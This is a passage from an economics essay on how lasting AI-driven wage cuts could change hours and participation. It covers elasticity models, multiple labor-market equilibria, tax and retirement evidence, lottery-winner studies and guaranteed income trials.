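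Unlike Fan's main estimates, though, they are broken down by age. The elasticity between the routine and non-routine groups is 5.4 for workers under 33, 3.0 for those between 33 and 46, and 1.4 for older workers. The middle estimate is very imprecise, but the pattern is plausible, since a 55-year-old accountant has more to lose by starting over and less time to recover the loss. Even if wages fall only in office work, she may have to choose between lower pay and retirement.

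In an extended version of the model with a separate equation for hours, real income grows by 8.7 percent. About a fifth of that growth comes from longer hours and 30 percent from a higher employment rate. However, the equation only allows hours to move in the same direction as pay. If pay fell, everyone would work shorter hours, so the model cannot represent a household that works more to protect its income.

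### How the response changes the wage

When pay falls everywhere, people's decisions about how much to work affect how far it falls. Suppose employers would want less labor at any given wage, and call the size of that drop d. Let n be the labor demand elasticity for the whole economy, the percentage rise in the labor employers want when the wage falls by 1 percent. Let e be the uncompensated elasticity of total labor supply, counting both hours and participation. If x is the change in the logarithm of the wage, then

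change in log labor demanded = −d − n × x

change in log labor supplied = e × x

The wage settles where the two are equal, which gives

change in log wage = −d / (n + e)

change in log labor = −e × d / (n + e)

Fan's pass-through formula is the same result for relative wages, with the mobility elasticity in place of e.

The table uses d = 0.10 and n = 0.5. The value for n is only an illustration, but it makes sense to set it below Fan's 1.34. If translators alone become cheaper, employers can shift work to them from other occupations, which they can't do when all labor becomes cheaper.

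| Supply elasticity e | Change in log wage | Change in log labor | Wage | Labor | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.133 | −0.033 | −12% | −3% | −15% |
| 0 | −0.200 | 0 | −18% | 0% | −18% |
| −0.2 | −0.333 | +0.067 | −28% | +7% | −23% |

With a labor supply elasticity of 0.25, some people leave or cut their hours, and the smaller supply of labor limits the fall in the wage to 18 percent for those still working. The wage falls by 28 percent if the elasticity is −0.2, because people respond to lower pay by working longer.

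In that last case, the wage would fall by 0.20 (all changes are in logs) if people didn't change how much they work. But they respond by working 0.04 more. Employers will take on that extra labor only if the wage drops by another 0.08, so people increase their work by a further 0.016, and the wage drops by another 0.032. Each wage drop is 40 percent as large as the one before, and all the drops add up to 0.333.

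The worker in the first section, whose elasticity was also −0.2, recovered $18 of a $100 loss by working longer. That calculation took the wage as given, which is still right for her because one person's extra hours have no noticeable effect on wages. But if everyone works longer, workers as a group end up with 23 percent less pay, compared with 18 percent less if nobody had responded, and they have less free time. Working longer reduces the group's total pay whenever n is below 1. If n were above 1, the extra hours would lower the wage by a smaller percentage than they raise the amount of work, so total pay would rise.

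Those who leave don't benefit from the higher wage. With an elasticity of 0.25, people still working earn 12 percent less per hour instead of 18 percent less, while those who leave earn nothing.

The wage settles only if n + e is greater than zero. If the wage slips 1 percent below its equilibrium, employers want n percent more labor, and when e is negative, people offer −e percent more. As long as n is larger than −e, employers run short of workers and bid the wage back up. With n at 0.5 and e at −0.5, people would offer as much extra work as employers wanted, and nothing would stop the fall. Even with e at −0.4, the formula gives a wage cut of 63 percent. That is not a reliable forecast, because people have a limited number of hours in the day and the elasticity can't stay constant over such a large change.

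### What goes wrong with the wrong elasticity

Suppose a modeler uses Fan's 3.12 for e in the formula, as if it measured the response of total labor supply. The wage then falls by less than 3 percent and the amount of work by more than 8 percent, whereas with an elasticity of 0.25 the wage fell by 12 percent and work by 3 percent. The modeler would expect a large fall in work and a small fall in pay, because the formula counts every worker who would have changed occupation as one who stops working.

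AI is unlikely to affect all occupations equally, so in practice we need both elasticities. Suppose office work and manual work each make up half of employment, and demand falls by 0.10 for office work only. This is the same as a fall of 0.05 for everyone, combined with a shift of 0.05 away from office work and toward manual work. The elasticity of total labor supply governs the general fall, and the mobility elasticity of 1.1 governs the shift. The results are:

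| Supply elasticity e | Office pay | Manual pay | Office pay relative to manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −8% | −5% | −4% |
| 0 | −11% | −8% | −4% |
| −0.2 | −17% | −14% | −4% |

Manual workers lose pay in every case, although demand for their work hasn't changed, because office workers move into manual jobs and employers can replace some manual work with cheaper office work. The pay gap between manual and office workers is the same whether people respond to lower pay by leaving or by working longer. We can therefore learn very little about total labor supply from studies that compare pay between more and less exposed occupations.

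The d in these examples must be net of the extra demand that AI creates by making things cheaper. In Korinek and colleagues' three main scenarios, the average wage ends up above the no-AI path, so d is negative on average. People with a negative elasticity would then work less than they would have without AI, which would raise pay further.

### When the same economy can settle at two wages

So far e has been the same at every wage. But a family may have a threshold wage, above which one income is enough and below which a second person goes to work. That can give the labor market two equilibria.

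Basu and Van, in *The Economics of Child Labor*, describe a case of this kind. They assume that parents send their children to work only if the family couldn't survive otherwise, and that employers can use children in place of adults. The market can then settle with high adult wages and no children at work. It can also settle with children at work, because their labor keeps adult wages too low for families to survive without the children's income.

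The same thing can happen with couples. Imagine 100 couples with one full-time earner each, whose partners take a job for one day a week if the hourly wage is below $20. Suppose n is 0.5 and employers want 100 full-time workers at $22 an hour. At that wage the partners stay at home, so this is an equilibrium. But if they all take the one-day jobs, there is 20 percent more labor, which employers will take on only at about $15.30. At that wage the partners want to work, so this is an equilibrium too. The couples work 20 percent more than in the first equilibrium and earn 17 percent less.

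A temporary shock could push this economy from one equilibrium to the other. If the wage dropped to $19 for a while, the partners would start work, and their extra labor would leave the wage at $15.30 even after demand recovered. This requires labor supply to rise by about half a percent, on average, for each 1 percent fall in the wage between $22 and $15.30. Many families would have to respond strongly at around the same wage. If their thresholds were spread out, for example from $25 down to $10, each small drop in pay would bring in only a few partners, and there might be just one equilibrium.

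*Unemployment and Wage Rigidity when Labor Supply is a Household Decision* (Basu, Genicot and Stiglitz, 2001) describes a second mechanism, the fear of unemployment. In the model, families can't be sure that the main earner will find work, so more family members look for jobs when jobs get scarcer. The extra job-seekers make it harder for everyone to find work, so the fear can be self-fulfilling.

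Suppose 100 families would each supply one worker if they felt sure of a job, and the market would clear at a wage of $20. The government sets a minimum wage of $18, at which employers would want 110 workers. If families are confident, only 100 people look for work, employers compete for them, and the wage returns to $20. If families fear unemployment, 180 people look for 110 jobs. Each has a 61 percent chance of finding one, low enough to justify the fear, and the wage stays at $18 because the law stops it from falling further. More people work than before, but for less money, and 70 can't find a job.

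Without the minimum wage, the 70 unemployed people would push the wage down, employers would hire more, and the second earners would leave the labor force once jobs were easy to find. In the version that Basu and colleagues prove, people also accept any job they are offered. If searching takes a lot of time or money, some people will give up when jobs are scarce, which reduces labor supply instead of raising it.

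The minimum wage is far below most office salaries, so it could hardly create this trap for accountants or programmers. Employers might create it by refusing to cut pay, for instance because they believe well-paid staff work better. But if they are only slow to cut pay, as in Korinek and colleagues' model, unemployment will most likely rise for a time and then fall as wages adjust, according to Basu and colleagues. AI could lead to two lasting equilibria, but this is fairly unlikely.

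### Couples who both do exposed work

When AI lowers pay in many occupations, it can reduce both partners' earnings at once. About 62 percent of American workers are in cognitive occupations, so if couples formed at random, both partners would hold such jobs in about 38 percent of two-earner couples. The true share is probably higher because people tend to marry someone with a similar education.

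Suppose a translator and an accountant each earn $1,000 a week. Each has a compensated labor supply elasticity of 0.3 and works less, earning 25 cents less, for each extra dollar from elsewhere, including the other's pay. If only the translator's wage falls by 10 percent, her hours hardly change because the substitution and income effects nearly cancel out. The accountant works about 2.5 percent longer at an unchanged wage and earns $25 more.

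If both wages fall by 10 percent, each partner responds both to a lower wage and to the other's loss. Their own wage cut shortens their hours by 0.5 percent and the other's loss lengthens them by 2.5 percent, so both work about 2 percent longer. They end up with about $1,836 instead of $2,000. The couple as a whole adds twice as many hours as when only one wage fell, at a lower rate of pay. (This leaves out any direct effect of one partner's wage on how much the other values free time.)

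When both partners' wages change together, such a couple has an uncompensated elasticity of about −0.2, although each partner's elasticity is slightly positive, at 0.05, when only their own wage changes. An economist who studied people whose pay fell while their partners' pay held up would estimate 0.05. Using that estimate to predict the effect of a general fall in pay would wrongly suggest that couples like this one would work less. In fact they would work longer hours, and the prediction would also miss the further fall in wages that those hours cause.

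The partners also lose some of their protection against unemployment. If the translator loses her job in an otherwise healthy economy, the accountant can usually support the family. When AI reduces demand for both kinds of work, they are more likely to lose their jobs around the same time, or be unable to get the extra hours they want. They might save more and work longer while they can. One of them might instead retrain for work that AI can't do, which means earning less for a year or two just as the other's pay is falling.

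## How strongly do hours and participation respond to wages?

In the previous section, the same drop in demand lowered the wage by 12 percent when the elasticity of total labor supply was 0.25 and by 28 percent when it was −0.2. Economists have estimated this elasticity for decades, mostly by studying how people respond when a tax or benefit changes their take-home pay. Most of these studies suggest that a modest pay cut would lead few people to stop working. The effect on hours is less certain, and they could rise or fall.

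### Who stops working

In *Does Indivisible Labor Explain the Difference Between Micro and Macro Elasticities?* (2011), Chetty, Guren and colleagues collected fifteen studies in which a reform or another outside event changed the reward for working. For each, they divided the percentage change in employment by the percentage change in take-home pay. The results range from 0.13 to 0.43. Nine studies of lasting changes average 0.25, so a 10 percent cut in take-home pay would lead about 2.5 percent of workers to stop working. If 60 percent of adults have jobs, that is 1.5 percent of all adults.

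Single mothers respond the most. Between 1984 and 1990, the amount that a typical American single mother gained by working rose 13 percent, from $7,469 to $8,458 a year, partly because a tax reform enlarged the earned income tax credit. Eissa and Liebman compared single mothers with single women without children and found that the reform raised the mothers' employment by 2.8 percentage points, from 73 percent, which implies an elasticity of 0.30.

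Another study of single mothers, by Meyer and Rosenbaum, reported a participation elasticity of 1.07, which Chetty and colleagues reduce to 0.43. Meyer and Rosenbaum had measured the change in the reward for working as a percentage of the mothers' full earnings, about $18,165. After taxes and lost benefits, however, these mothers gained only $7,270 by working, so the same change was a much larger percentage of their gain. Either number could apply to a pay cut caused by AI, depending on how taxes and benefits adjust. If a mother's taxes and lost benefits shrink in proportion to her pay, a 10 percent pay cut lowers her gain from working by 10 percent, and about 4 percent of such mothers would stop working. If her taxes and lost benefits stay the same in dollars, the $1,817 cut comes entirely out of her $7,270 gain, lowering it by 25 percent, and about 11 percent would stop.

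Researchers study people close to retirement using pension rules, which change how much another year of work is worth. Gruber and Wise's comparison of rich countries implies an elasticity of 0.23 for men aged 59, and a study of California teachers implies 0.18. Manoli and Weber find 0.12 for men and 0.38 for women.

The estimates for married women are lower than one might expect. After a 1993 tax increase, some American wives kept 58 cents of each extra dollar they earned, down from 69 cents. Their employment rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 48.3 percent, which gives an elasticity of 0.15.

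Men aged 25 to 54 rarely appear in these studies because nearly all of them work. Chetty and colleagues put these men's elasticity near zero, although they also cite British estimates of 0.27 for single men and 0.53 for married men. Because researchers have mostly studied groups with weaker ties to work, the average elasticity for the whole population is probably below 0.25. The accountants and programmers whose pay AI threatens most are closer to these men than to the single mothers in their ties to work.

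### How much hours change

Hours are harder to study because people lose very little by ignoring a small change in pay. Take the worker from the first section, who earns $25 an hour for 40 hours and has a compensated elasticity of 0.3. If we leave out the income effect, a 1 percent pay cut makes her ideal week 7 minutes shorter. The shorter week would be worth about 1.5 cents to her, so she won't ask her boss for it. A 10 percent cut makes her ideal week 72 minutes shorter, and getting that week would be worth $1.50, a hundred times as much.

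Many estimates come from small tax changes, and they probably understate the response to a large one, because people lose little by not adjusting their hours to a small change. Chetty and colleagues cite an average compensated hours elasticity of 0.15, which rises to 0.33 after a correction for this lack of adjustment. Estimates of whether people work at all need less correction, because someone who stays in a job that no longer pays enough can lose far more than someone who works slightly too many hours.

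A compensated elasticity leaves out the effect of being poorer. McClelland and Mok (2012), in *A Review of Recent Research on Labor Supply Elasticities*, written for the Congressional Budget Office, conclude that this income effect still appears smaller than the substitution effect for men and single women. If so, these groups would work somewhat less after a pay cut. A 1996 review by the same office found that participation responds more to wages than hours do.

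### Married women now respond less

Blau and Kahn (2007), in *Changes in the Labor Supply Behavior of Married Women*, used March CPS data to estimate that the elasticity of married women's annual hours with respect to their own wages fell by 50 to 56 percent from 1980 to 2000. Their response to their husbands' wages fell by 38 to 47 percent. Using a 1980 elasticity to predict wives' hours in 2000 would therefore overstate the response to their own wages by a factor of two or more.

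One likely reason is that more wives had careers they didn't want to interrupt. NBER's *Changing Work Behavior of Married Women* suggests that the risk of divorce also gave them a reason to keep an income of their own. Whatever the reasons, wives had become more like husbands, who mostly keep working whether pay is good or mediocre.

The decline in elasticities seems to have ended around 2000. *The Evolution of the Wage Elasticity of Labor Supply over Time* (2023) finds that uncompensated elasticities rose slightly between 2000 and 2020, almost entirely because participation became more responsive. It compares people with different wages at the same time, and well-paid people may also like their work more or have fewer duties at home. This makes the estimated size of the elasticities less believable than their trend, but the trend is still a reason not to assume that responses will keep shrinking.

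### Why temporary pay changes are a poor guide

Some of the best-known evidence comes from pay changes that people knew were temporary. In 1987, for example, Icelanders paid no income tax on that year's earnings. Economists use such episodes to estimate the Frisch elasticity. Chetty and colleagues collected six such studies of participation, with an average elasticity of 0.32. Only two estimates cover hours, one of them also from Iceland, and they average 0.54.

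Models in which people's willingness to work drives booms and recessions require far larger elasticities, between 2.6 and 4 for total hours. At those values, a temporary 10 percent pay cut would reduce hours by roughly a quarter or more. Chetty and colleagues found that one such model predicted about five times the rise in employment that Iceland actually had, and nearly four times the actual response to a temporary work subsidy for welfare recipients in Canada.

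Even the smaller estimates may be too high. Elminejad, Havranek and colleagues (2023), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Labor Supply*, gathered more than 700 Frisch estimates, which average 0.5 for hours and 0.5 for participation. After correcting for journals' tendency to favor large effects and giving more weight to studies of reforms and similar events, they get about 0.2 for hours and very little for participation. They consider 0.25 the best figure for the two combined.

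The Frisch elasticity ignores the lifetime income that people lose when a wage cut lasts. The importance of this omission is easy to miss because Frisch and compensated elasticities are often close. Chetty and colleagues point out that the gap between them depends on the square of the income effect, so it can be small even when the income effect is large. Using the formulas from the first section, someone with a compensated elasticity of 0.3 and a marginal propensity to earn of −0.25 has a Frisch elasticity of 0.4 but an uncompensated elasticity of only 0.05. A modeler who used the Frisch elasticity would expect a lasting 10 percent wage cut to shorten this person's workweek by 4 percent instead of the correct 0.5 percent.

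The Frisch elasticity is still useful because the compensated elasticity can't exceed it. Chetty and colleagues recommend compensated elasticities of 0.3 for hours and 0.25 for participation, for a total of 0.55. If Elminejad and colleagues are right, the total compensated elasticity is at most 0.25. The table shows each figure after subtracting the income effect, using the responses of Swedish and American lottery winners.

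| Compensated elasticity of total work | Uncompensated, Swedish income effect (−0.11) | Uncompensated, American income effect (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.25 |

A lasting 10 percent wage cut could therefore reduce total work by about 4 percent or raise it by 2.5 percent. These figures are rough, partly because some of the participation studies used for the 0.55 estimate already include part of the income effect.

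### Where the lost money goes

A tax and a wage cut both lower take-home pay, but the government spends the tax revenue. Suppose a 10 percent tax takes $100 a week from a worker who earns $1,000, and the government spends it on health care that she would otherwise have bought herself. She is about as well off as before, but she takes home 10 percent less for each hour of work. Only the substitution effect remains, so with a compensated elasticity of 0.3 she works about 3 percent less.

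If her wage falls by 10 percent because of AI, the $100 she loses goes to the owners of computers or to her employer's customers. She may get a little of it back if she owns shares. Apart from that, she is poorer, and her hours might fall or rise by 2 percent, as in the first section.

This problem is most serious in comparisons between countries. Prescott's data on taxes and hours in rich countries imply an elasticity of about 0.7. Chetty and colleagues treat this as a compensated elasticity because they count public spending as income for the population as a whole. Applying the same number to a wage loss would greatly overstate the fall in work. Studies of small groups are less affected. For example, single mothers who received a larger tax credit did become richer, at the expense of other taxpayers.

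If a government taxed the gains from AI and used the revenue to replace the income workers had lost, the tax-based estimates would become more relevant. The worker above would then have a reason to cut her hours by about 3 percent, because she would no longer need to make up the loss.

### Do people work more when wages fall, if they work less when wages rise?

Over the long run, people have worked less as they have grown richer. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, report that hours fall by a little under 0.5 percent a year, both historically and across countries. Hours show no such trend in the postwar United States. Boppart and Krusell explain the decline with an income effect that slightly outweighs the substitution effect.

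Their theory gives a simple way to calculate the elasticity. In the notation of a related presentation by Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017),

hours next year / hours this year = (productivity next year / productivity this year)^(−ν)

If productivity grows by 2 percent a year and hours fall by 0.45 percent, then 0.9955 = 1.02^(−ν), so ν is about 0.23. When wages rise in step with productivity, the uncompensated elasticity is −ν, or about −0.23. The World Inequality Database (2025) estimates that global annual hours fell from about 3,200 in 1800 to 2,100 today, while output per hour rose from €0.70 to €16. In logarithms, hours fell by 0.42 and productivity rose by 3.13, which gives an elasticity closer to zero, at −0.13.

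Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2017), in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, find that adults in poor countries work considerably more than those in rich ones. More of them are employed, and those with jobs work longer hours. The pattern holds for men and women and at every age and level of education. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, the same economists compare income effects with taxes and conclude that income effects matter more. Within most countries, better-paid workers also work shorter hours, but Bick and colleagues find that in the richest countries hours are flat or rise with the wage.

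In *Global Working Hours*, Gethin and Saez find only a weak link between hours per adult and national income across 160 countries. Teenagers work less in richer countries because they are in school, and older people work less because they have pensions. Among adults aged 20 to 59, men work somewhat fewer hours in richer countries, but more women have jobs. Gethin writes in an IMF article (2026) that income explains little of the remaining variation once schooling and pensions are accounted for. The cross-country elasticity may therefore be close to zero for people of working age.

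Studies of individuals tend to find small positive elasticities, while the long-run trend implies a negative one. *Reconciling Micro Elasticities with the Macro Decline in Labor Supply* attributes the difference to income from capital. Studies of individuals hold this income constant, but as a country grows, profits, rents and interest rise along with wages, which makes the income effect stronger.

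The utility function from the first section shows how large the difference can be. There, a worker adjusts her hours so that

γ × change in hours = change in wage + η × change in consumption

where all changes are percentages and η is negative. Let s be the share of her income that comes from work. If the rest stays fixed, her consumption changes by s times the combined change in her wage and hours, and her uncompensated elasticity is

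(1 + sη) / (γ − sη)

With the earlier values of η = −1.67 and γ = 1.67, someone who lives entirely on her pay has an elasticity of −0.2. So does someone whose capital income always moves in proportion to her pay. If 40 percent of her income comes from capital and that amount stays fixed when her pay changes, her elasticity is zero, even though her tastes are the same.

AI could lower wages while raising capital income, a combination that the long-run data don't contain. A family with large investments could become richer as its wages fell, and would then have reason to work less. The negative elasticity applies best to families who live on wages alone. If their wages fell by 10 percent, an elasticity of −0.2 would mean adding about 48 minutes to a 40-hour week.

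There are other reasons to doubt that lower wages would reverse the long decline in work. According to the World Inequality Database, unions and working-class parties played a critical role in shortening the working week. A fall in wages wouldn't automatically abolish paid vacations or the 40-hour week, and it wouldn't send teenagers out of school. Pensions are more vulnerable, since many governments finance them from taxes on wages, and some older people might have to keep working if benefits shrank.

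If AI only stops wages from growing, the predicted effect is smaller. In a country where hours would otherwise have fallen by 0.45 percent a year, ten years of flat wages would leave hours 4 to 5 percent higher than they would have been without AI, but no higher than today.

### Asking people what pay cut would make them stop

Mui and Schoefer (2025), in *Reservation Raises*, asked people directly how much their pay would have to change before they would stop or start working. They surveyed about 2,000 people in the United States in the spring of 2019 and about 3,500 in Germany later that year.

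The American survey asked employees how large a pay cut for one month would make them choose unpaid leave for that month instead. Their pay would return to normal afterward, and they couldn't take another job during the month. The survey asked unemployed people to consider starting a new job a month early at lower pay, and it asked people outside the labor force what bonus would persuade them to take a job for at least a month.

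Each answer gives a reservation raise, which is the lowest pay a person would accept divided by the pay she gets or could expect. Someone who earns $4,000 a month and would take the month off if it paid less than $3,600 has a reservation raise of 0.9. The number of people below each value traces out the participation curve. If pay fell by 10 percent everywhere, only people with a reservation raise below 0.9 would still want to work.

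The table shows the percentage of all adults who would no longer want to work after a wage cut, next to the percentage implied by an elasticity of 0.25. The figures for a 20 percent cut are extrapolations. They assume that each percentage point beyond 10 percent would lead the same share of adults to stop wanting to work as each point between 5 and 10 percent.

| Cut in all pay | Elasticity of 0.25 | United States | Germany | Germany, without people who named their current pay |
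|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 14.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 3 | about 38 | about 10 | about 4 |

Taken literally, the American answers mean that a 10 percent wage cut would lead more than a third of workers to take the month off, an elasticity of 3.7. The German elasticity is 1.2. Mui and Schoefer's text also gives 1.68 for the American cut, which doesn't match the shares the paper reports.

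In the American data, the share of adults who say they would stop working jumps from 5.6 percent at a 3 percent wage cut to 14.4 percent at a 5 percent cut. I doubt that so many people are this close to stopping. The question used 5 percent as its example, so some respondents may have repeated it. The German survey gave no such example and asked for amounts of money instead of percentages, and its share is nearly the same at both cuts.

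Another problem with the German figures is that about 5.4 percent of adults gave exactly their current pay, or their expected pay if unemployed, as the lowest they would accept, so even a tiny cut would make them stop. Some may really be indifferent between working and not working, but others probably just gave their normal salary. Without them, a 10 percent cut leads 1.9 percent of adults to stop, an elasticity of about 0.3, which is close to what the tax studies find.

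The survey also concerns a single month. An accountant might give up a month's reduced pay for a long vacation, but she couldn't do the same for ten years. A lasting cut would make her poorer, which lowers the pay she is willing to accept. For half of the employed and unemployed Germans, the question mentioned that they might have to quit to get the month off. Their answers were similar, so a guaranteed return to the job doesn't explain the results. An earlier draft, Mui and Schoefer's *The Aggregate Labor Supply Curve at the Extensive Margin* (2019), reports suggestive evidence that the reservation wages people state correlate only imperfectly with whether they work.

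### Fixed hours, large cuts and pay rises

Many people can't choose their hours. An employer may offer 40 hours or nothing, and a salaried accountant who stays late usually earns nothing extra that month. If she wants to work 48 minutes more each week to make up for a pay cut, she may have to find a second job, which would probably require more time than that. But if one worker in ten took a second job for eight hours a week, average hours would still rise by 48 minutes, or 2 percent. The average response could therefore resemble the theory's prediction even if most people didn't change their hours.

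Researchers have tried to avoid the problem of fixed hours by studying taxi drivers and bicycle messengers, who can decide each day how much to work. Chetty and colleagues question whether these workers' responses are a better guide for the whole economy, since most workers' hours will still be constrained when wages change. This is a good argument for the first year or two, but over a decade people can change employers, and firms can offer longer or shorter weeks if enough workers want them. The response to a lasting, general fall in pay could then be larger than studies of small groups suggest, whether people want to work more or less.

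It is also risky to extrapolate from a small wage cut to a large one. Participation depends on how many people have reservation wages just below the current wage, and many people may fall in one range and few in the next. In the German survey, a 1 percent cut leads 5.6 percent of adults to stop working, and extending the cut to 10 percent adds only 1.7 percentage points. Multiplying the first response by ten would predict that 56 percent of adults, almost every worker in Germany, would stop.

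Much of the evidence on participation comes from events that raised take-home pay, such as the American tax credit and Iceland's tax-free year, and people may respond differently to a cut. In Mui and Schoefer's data, the participation elasticity for a 10 percent raise is 0.96 in the United States, about a quarter of the elasticity for a 10 percent cut, and 0.41 in Germany, about a third. Most people outside the labor force are retired, studying or unable to work, and higher pay won't change that, while more of the people with jobs may be close to quitting. However, the German asymmetry depends heavily on respondents who named their current pay, and the wives who faced the 1993 tax increase hardly responded to a real cut of 16 percent.

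Debt could make people respond to a wage cut by working more. A couple who took out a mortgage when both salaries were rising must make the same payments after both salaries fall. They may work longer hours than they did before their pay went up, at least until they can sell the house.

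## How much less do people work when they have income from other sources?

In studies of wage cuts, the income and substitution effects are mixed together. A lottery win makes a person richer without changing her wage, so any resulting drop in her work is a pure income effect and measures her marginal propensity to earn. With the compensated elasticity of 0.3 used in the first section, a worker's hours fall after a wage cut if this propensity is −0.1 and rise if it is −0.5. The direction changes at −0.3.

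### Two large studies of lottery winners

Cesarini and colleagues followed about 200,000 players of three Swedish lotteries, aged 21 to 64. One lottery paid prizes on savings accounts in place of interest, one sold monthly subscriptions, and one sold scratch cards. Most players won less than $1,400, but almost 1,500 prizes exceeded $140,000 (1 million kronor) after tax. People who buy more tickets win more and may differ in other ways, so the researchers compared only players who had the same chance of a large prize.

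A $140,000 lottery prize lowered winners' yearly earnings by about 5.5 percent of average earnings. The drop began almost immediately and lasted more than ten years. Winners worked 1.3 hours less per week, and the share earning more than $3,500 a year fell by 2 percentage points. People who stopped working accounted for roughly 40 percent of the lost earnings. Winners who got monthly installments responded much like those who got a lump sum, so they seem to have planned ahead.

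Golosov and colleagues used tax records to compare 90,731 Americans of the same ages who won at least $30,000 in a state lottery with people who won later. The average win was worth about $8,000 a year over the rest of the winner's life, about the size of a serious pay cut. Winners' wage earnings fell by about 10 percent in the first year and remained lower. Each extra $100,000 reduced the probability that the winner had a job by 3.7 percentage points. As in Sweden, people who stopped working accounted for about 40 percent of the fall in household earnings.

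The poorest quarter of American lottery winners cut their earnings by 31 cents per extra dollar of yearly income, and the richest quarter by 67 cents. But each $100,000 won raised the chance of stopping work by 5.2 percentage points for the poorest quarter, compared with 2.3 for the richest.

### Are −0.11 and −0.5 comparable?

The Swedish figure of −0.11 counts only the winner's own earnings, after tax. (It comes from a 2015 draft, and the published average is −0.08.) The American figure of −0.52 counts both partners' earnings, before tax. Golosov and colleagues recalculated both on common definitions, using a 30-year-old winner for Sweden:

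| Change in earnings per extra dollar of income | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Household, before tax | −0.33 | −0.52 |
| Winner only, before tax | −0.27 | −0.43 |
| Winner only, after tax | −0.14 | −0.41 |

American lottery winners therefore respond about 1.6 times as strongly as Swedish winners before tax and almost three times as strongly after tax, rather than five times. The Swedish figure halves after tax because taxes would have taken a large part of the earnings that winners gave up. The after-tax figure also includes pensions and unemployment benefits, which rose slightly for winners who cut back.

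The Swedish numbers cover a lifetime, including retirement, and the American ones cover a single year, but this difference matters little. Swedish winners' after-tax income fell by 0.58 kronor a year per 100 kronor won. For the average winner, who was 49, 100 kronor would provide about 4.4 kronor a year until age 80. Their after-tax income therefore fell by about 0.13 kronor for each krona of yearly income the prize could provide (−0.58 / 4.4 = −0.13).

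The after-tax figures are the right ones for predicting the response to a wage cut, because people weigh free time against take-home pay. American households gave up about 42 cents of take-home pay per extra dollar. The Swedish 14 cents becomes about 18 if we add the spouse's response. With a compensated elasticity of 0.3, the uncompensated elasticity is then −0.12 in the United States and 0.12 in Sweden. After a 10 percent wage cut, a 40-hour week would get about half an hour longer or half an hour shorter. The sign still depends on the country, but both responses are smaller than the original figures implied. (Cesarini and colleagues' own model has a compensated elasticity of only 0.1 and an uncompensated one near zero, though the utility function they chose more or less guarantees the second result.)

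The American estimate is also odd. People who won less than $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 per $100 won. Spread over the rest of a typical winner's life, $100 provides only about $4.50 a year, so these winners would have given up more than a dollar of earnings for each extra dollar of income, which can't happen in the standard model. They may have spent the money within a few years, or something other than the money may have lowered their earnings around the time they won, although earnings show no decline beforehand. The Swedish study is less vulnerable to the second problem because it mostly compares large prizes with small ones. However, an American study of parents by Bulman and co-authors also compares large and small prizes, and its estimate per dollar is close to Golosov and colleagues'. The American figure may be somewhat too high, but the case for discarding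 it isn't strong.

### A thousand dollars a month

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied a smaller, temporary income. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profits paid 1,000 randomly chosen people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined, and their household income averaged about $29,900, so the payments raised it by 40 percent.

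Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours per week than the control group, counting people without jobs as working zero hours. The share with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower, based on surveys combined with employers' reports to the state. The drop is 2.3 points using surveys alone and 6.6 using employers' reports alone, partly because those reports omit gig and contract work. Vivalt and colleagues call this drop in employment a fall in participation. But recipients were also more likely to be looking for a job, and the official measure of labor force participation counts job seekers, so it probably fell by less.

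Household earnings fell by about 28 cents per dollar received, close to the 31-cent drop among the poorest quarter of American lottery winners. This comparison makes sense only if recipients treated the payments as money to live on now, which they seem to have done, since they saved very little. If they had spread the $36,000 over the rest of their lives, as lottery winners appear to do, each year's extra income would have been much smaller, and their earnings would have fallen much less.

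Recipients of the cash payments spent almost a month longer between jobs, but their work didn't improve, despite some supporters' hope that recipients would hold out for better jobs. The researchers can rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure.

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviewed 30 randomized American trials. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, which include Vivalt and colleagues', employment fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. Across all 30, it rose by 0.8 points on average, which seems to contradict the results above, but half of the trials had 151 recipients or fewer. In a trial of that size, with about half of the participants employed, chance alone can easily shift the estimate by 10 points in either direction. The individual results range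 from −18.9 to +20 points.

The 26 smaller trials average about +1.4 points. Chance should mostly cancel out across that many trials, so something else may explain the difference. The trials lost touch with 37 percent of their participants on average. If recipients who had stopped working were harder to reach than similar people in the control group, the payments would look better for employment than they were. All 30 trials also overlapped with the pandemic or its aftermath, when other government payments and the job market were changing quickly.

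Small payments have small effects that are hard to detect. Baby's First Years, a trial that gave low-income mothers $333 a month, found no effect on their employment. If the mothers had responded as strongly per dollar as the participants in Vivalt and colleagues' study, their employment would have fallen by only about 1.4 percentage points. The same response per dollar would mean a fall of about 0.6 percentage points for the dividend that Alaska pays its residents from oil revenue, which was about $1,600 in 2019. One study that Corinth and Mayhew cite found no effect of the dividend on work, while another found modest reductions. When everyone in a state receives money, they spend some of it locally, which may create jobs and hide a fall in labor supply.

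### Income that depends on not working

People in these studies keep their money whether or not they work, but Americans on Social Security Disability Insurance can lose their benefit if they earn more than a modest amount. The program therefore discourages work both by providing income and by withdrawing it from people who earn too much. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) measured the combined effect by comparing applicants whose examiners approved more or fewer applications. About 23 percent of applicants were borderline cases, whose result depended on which examiner they got. Without the benefit, employment in this group would have been 28 percentage points higher. They found no effect for applicants with the most severe impairments and an effect of 50 points for those with the least severe.

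The effects of disability benefits on work are far larger than those of unconditional cash. They are less useful for estimating a general income effect than for predicting who might leave work if AI lowers pay. The benefit depends on past earnings, so it doesn't shrink when current wages fall. A healthy accountant can't claim it, but a colleague with chronic back pain who may have kept working at $40 an hour may prefer the benefit at $30, if she can get it.

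### Do losses work like gains in reverse?

Unlike lottery winners, workers whose pay falls become poorer. In the standard model, a small loss of income raises hours worked by as much as an equal gain lowers them. In practice, lottery winners can cut their hours or quit when they choose, but people who want more hours need an employer to offer them.

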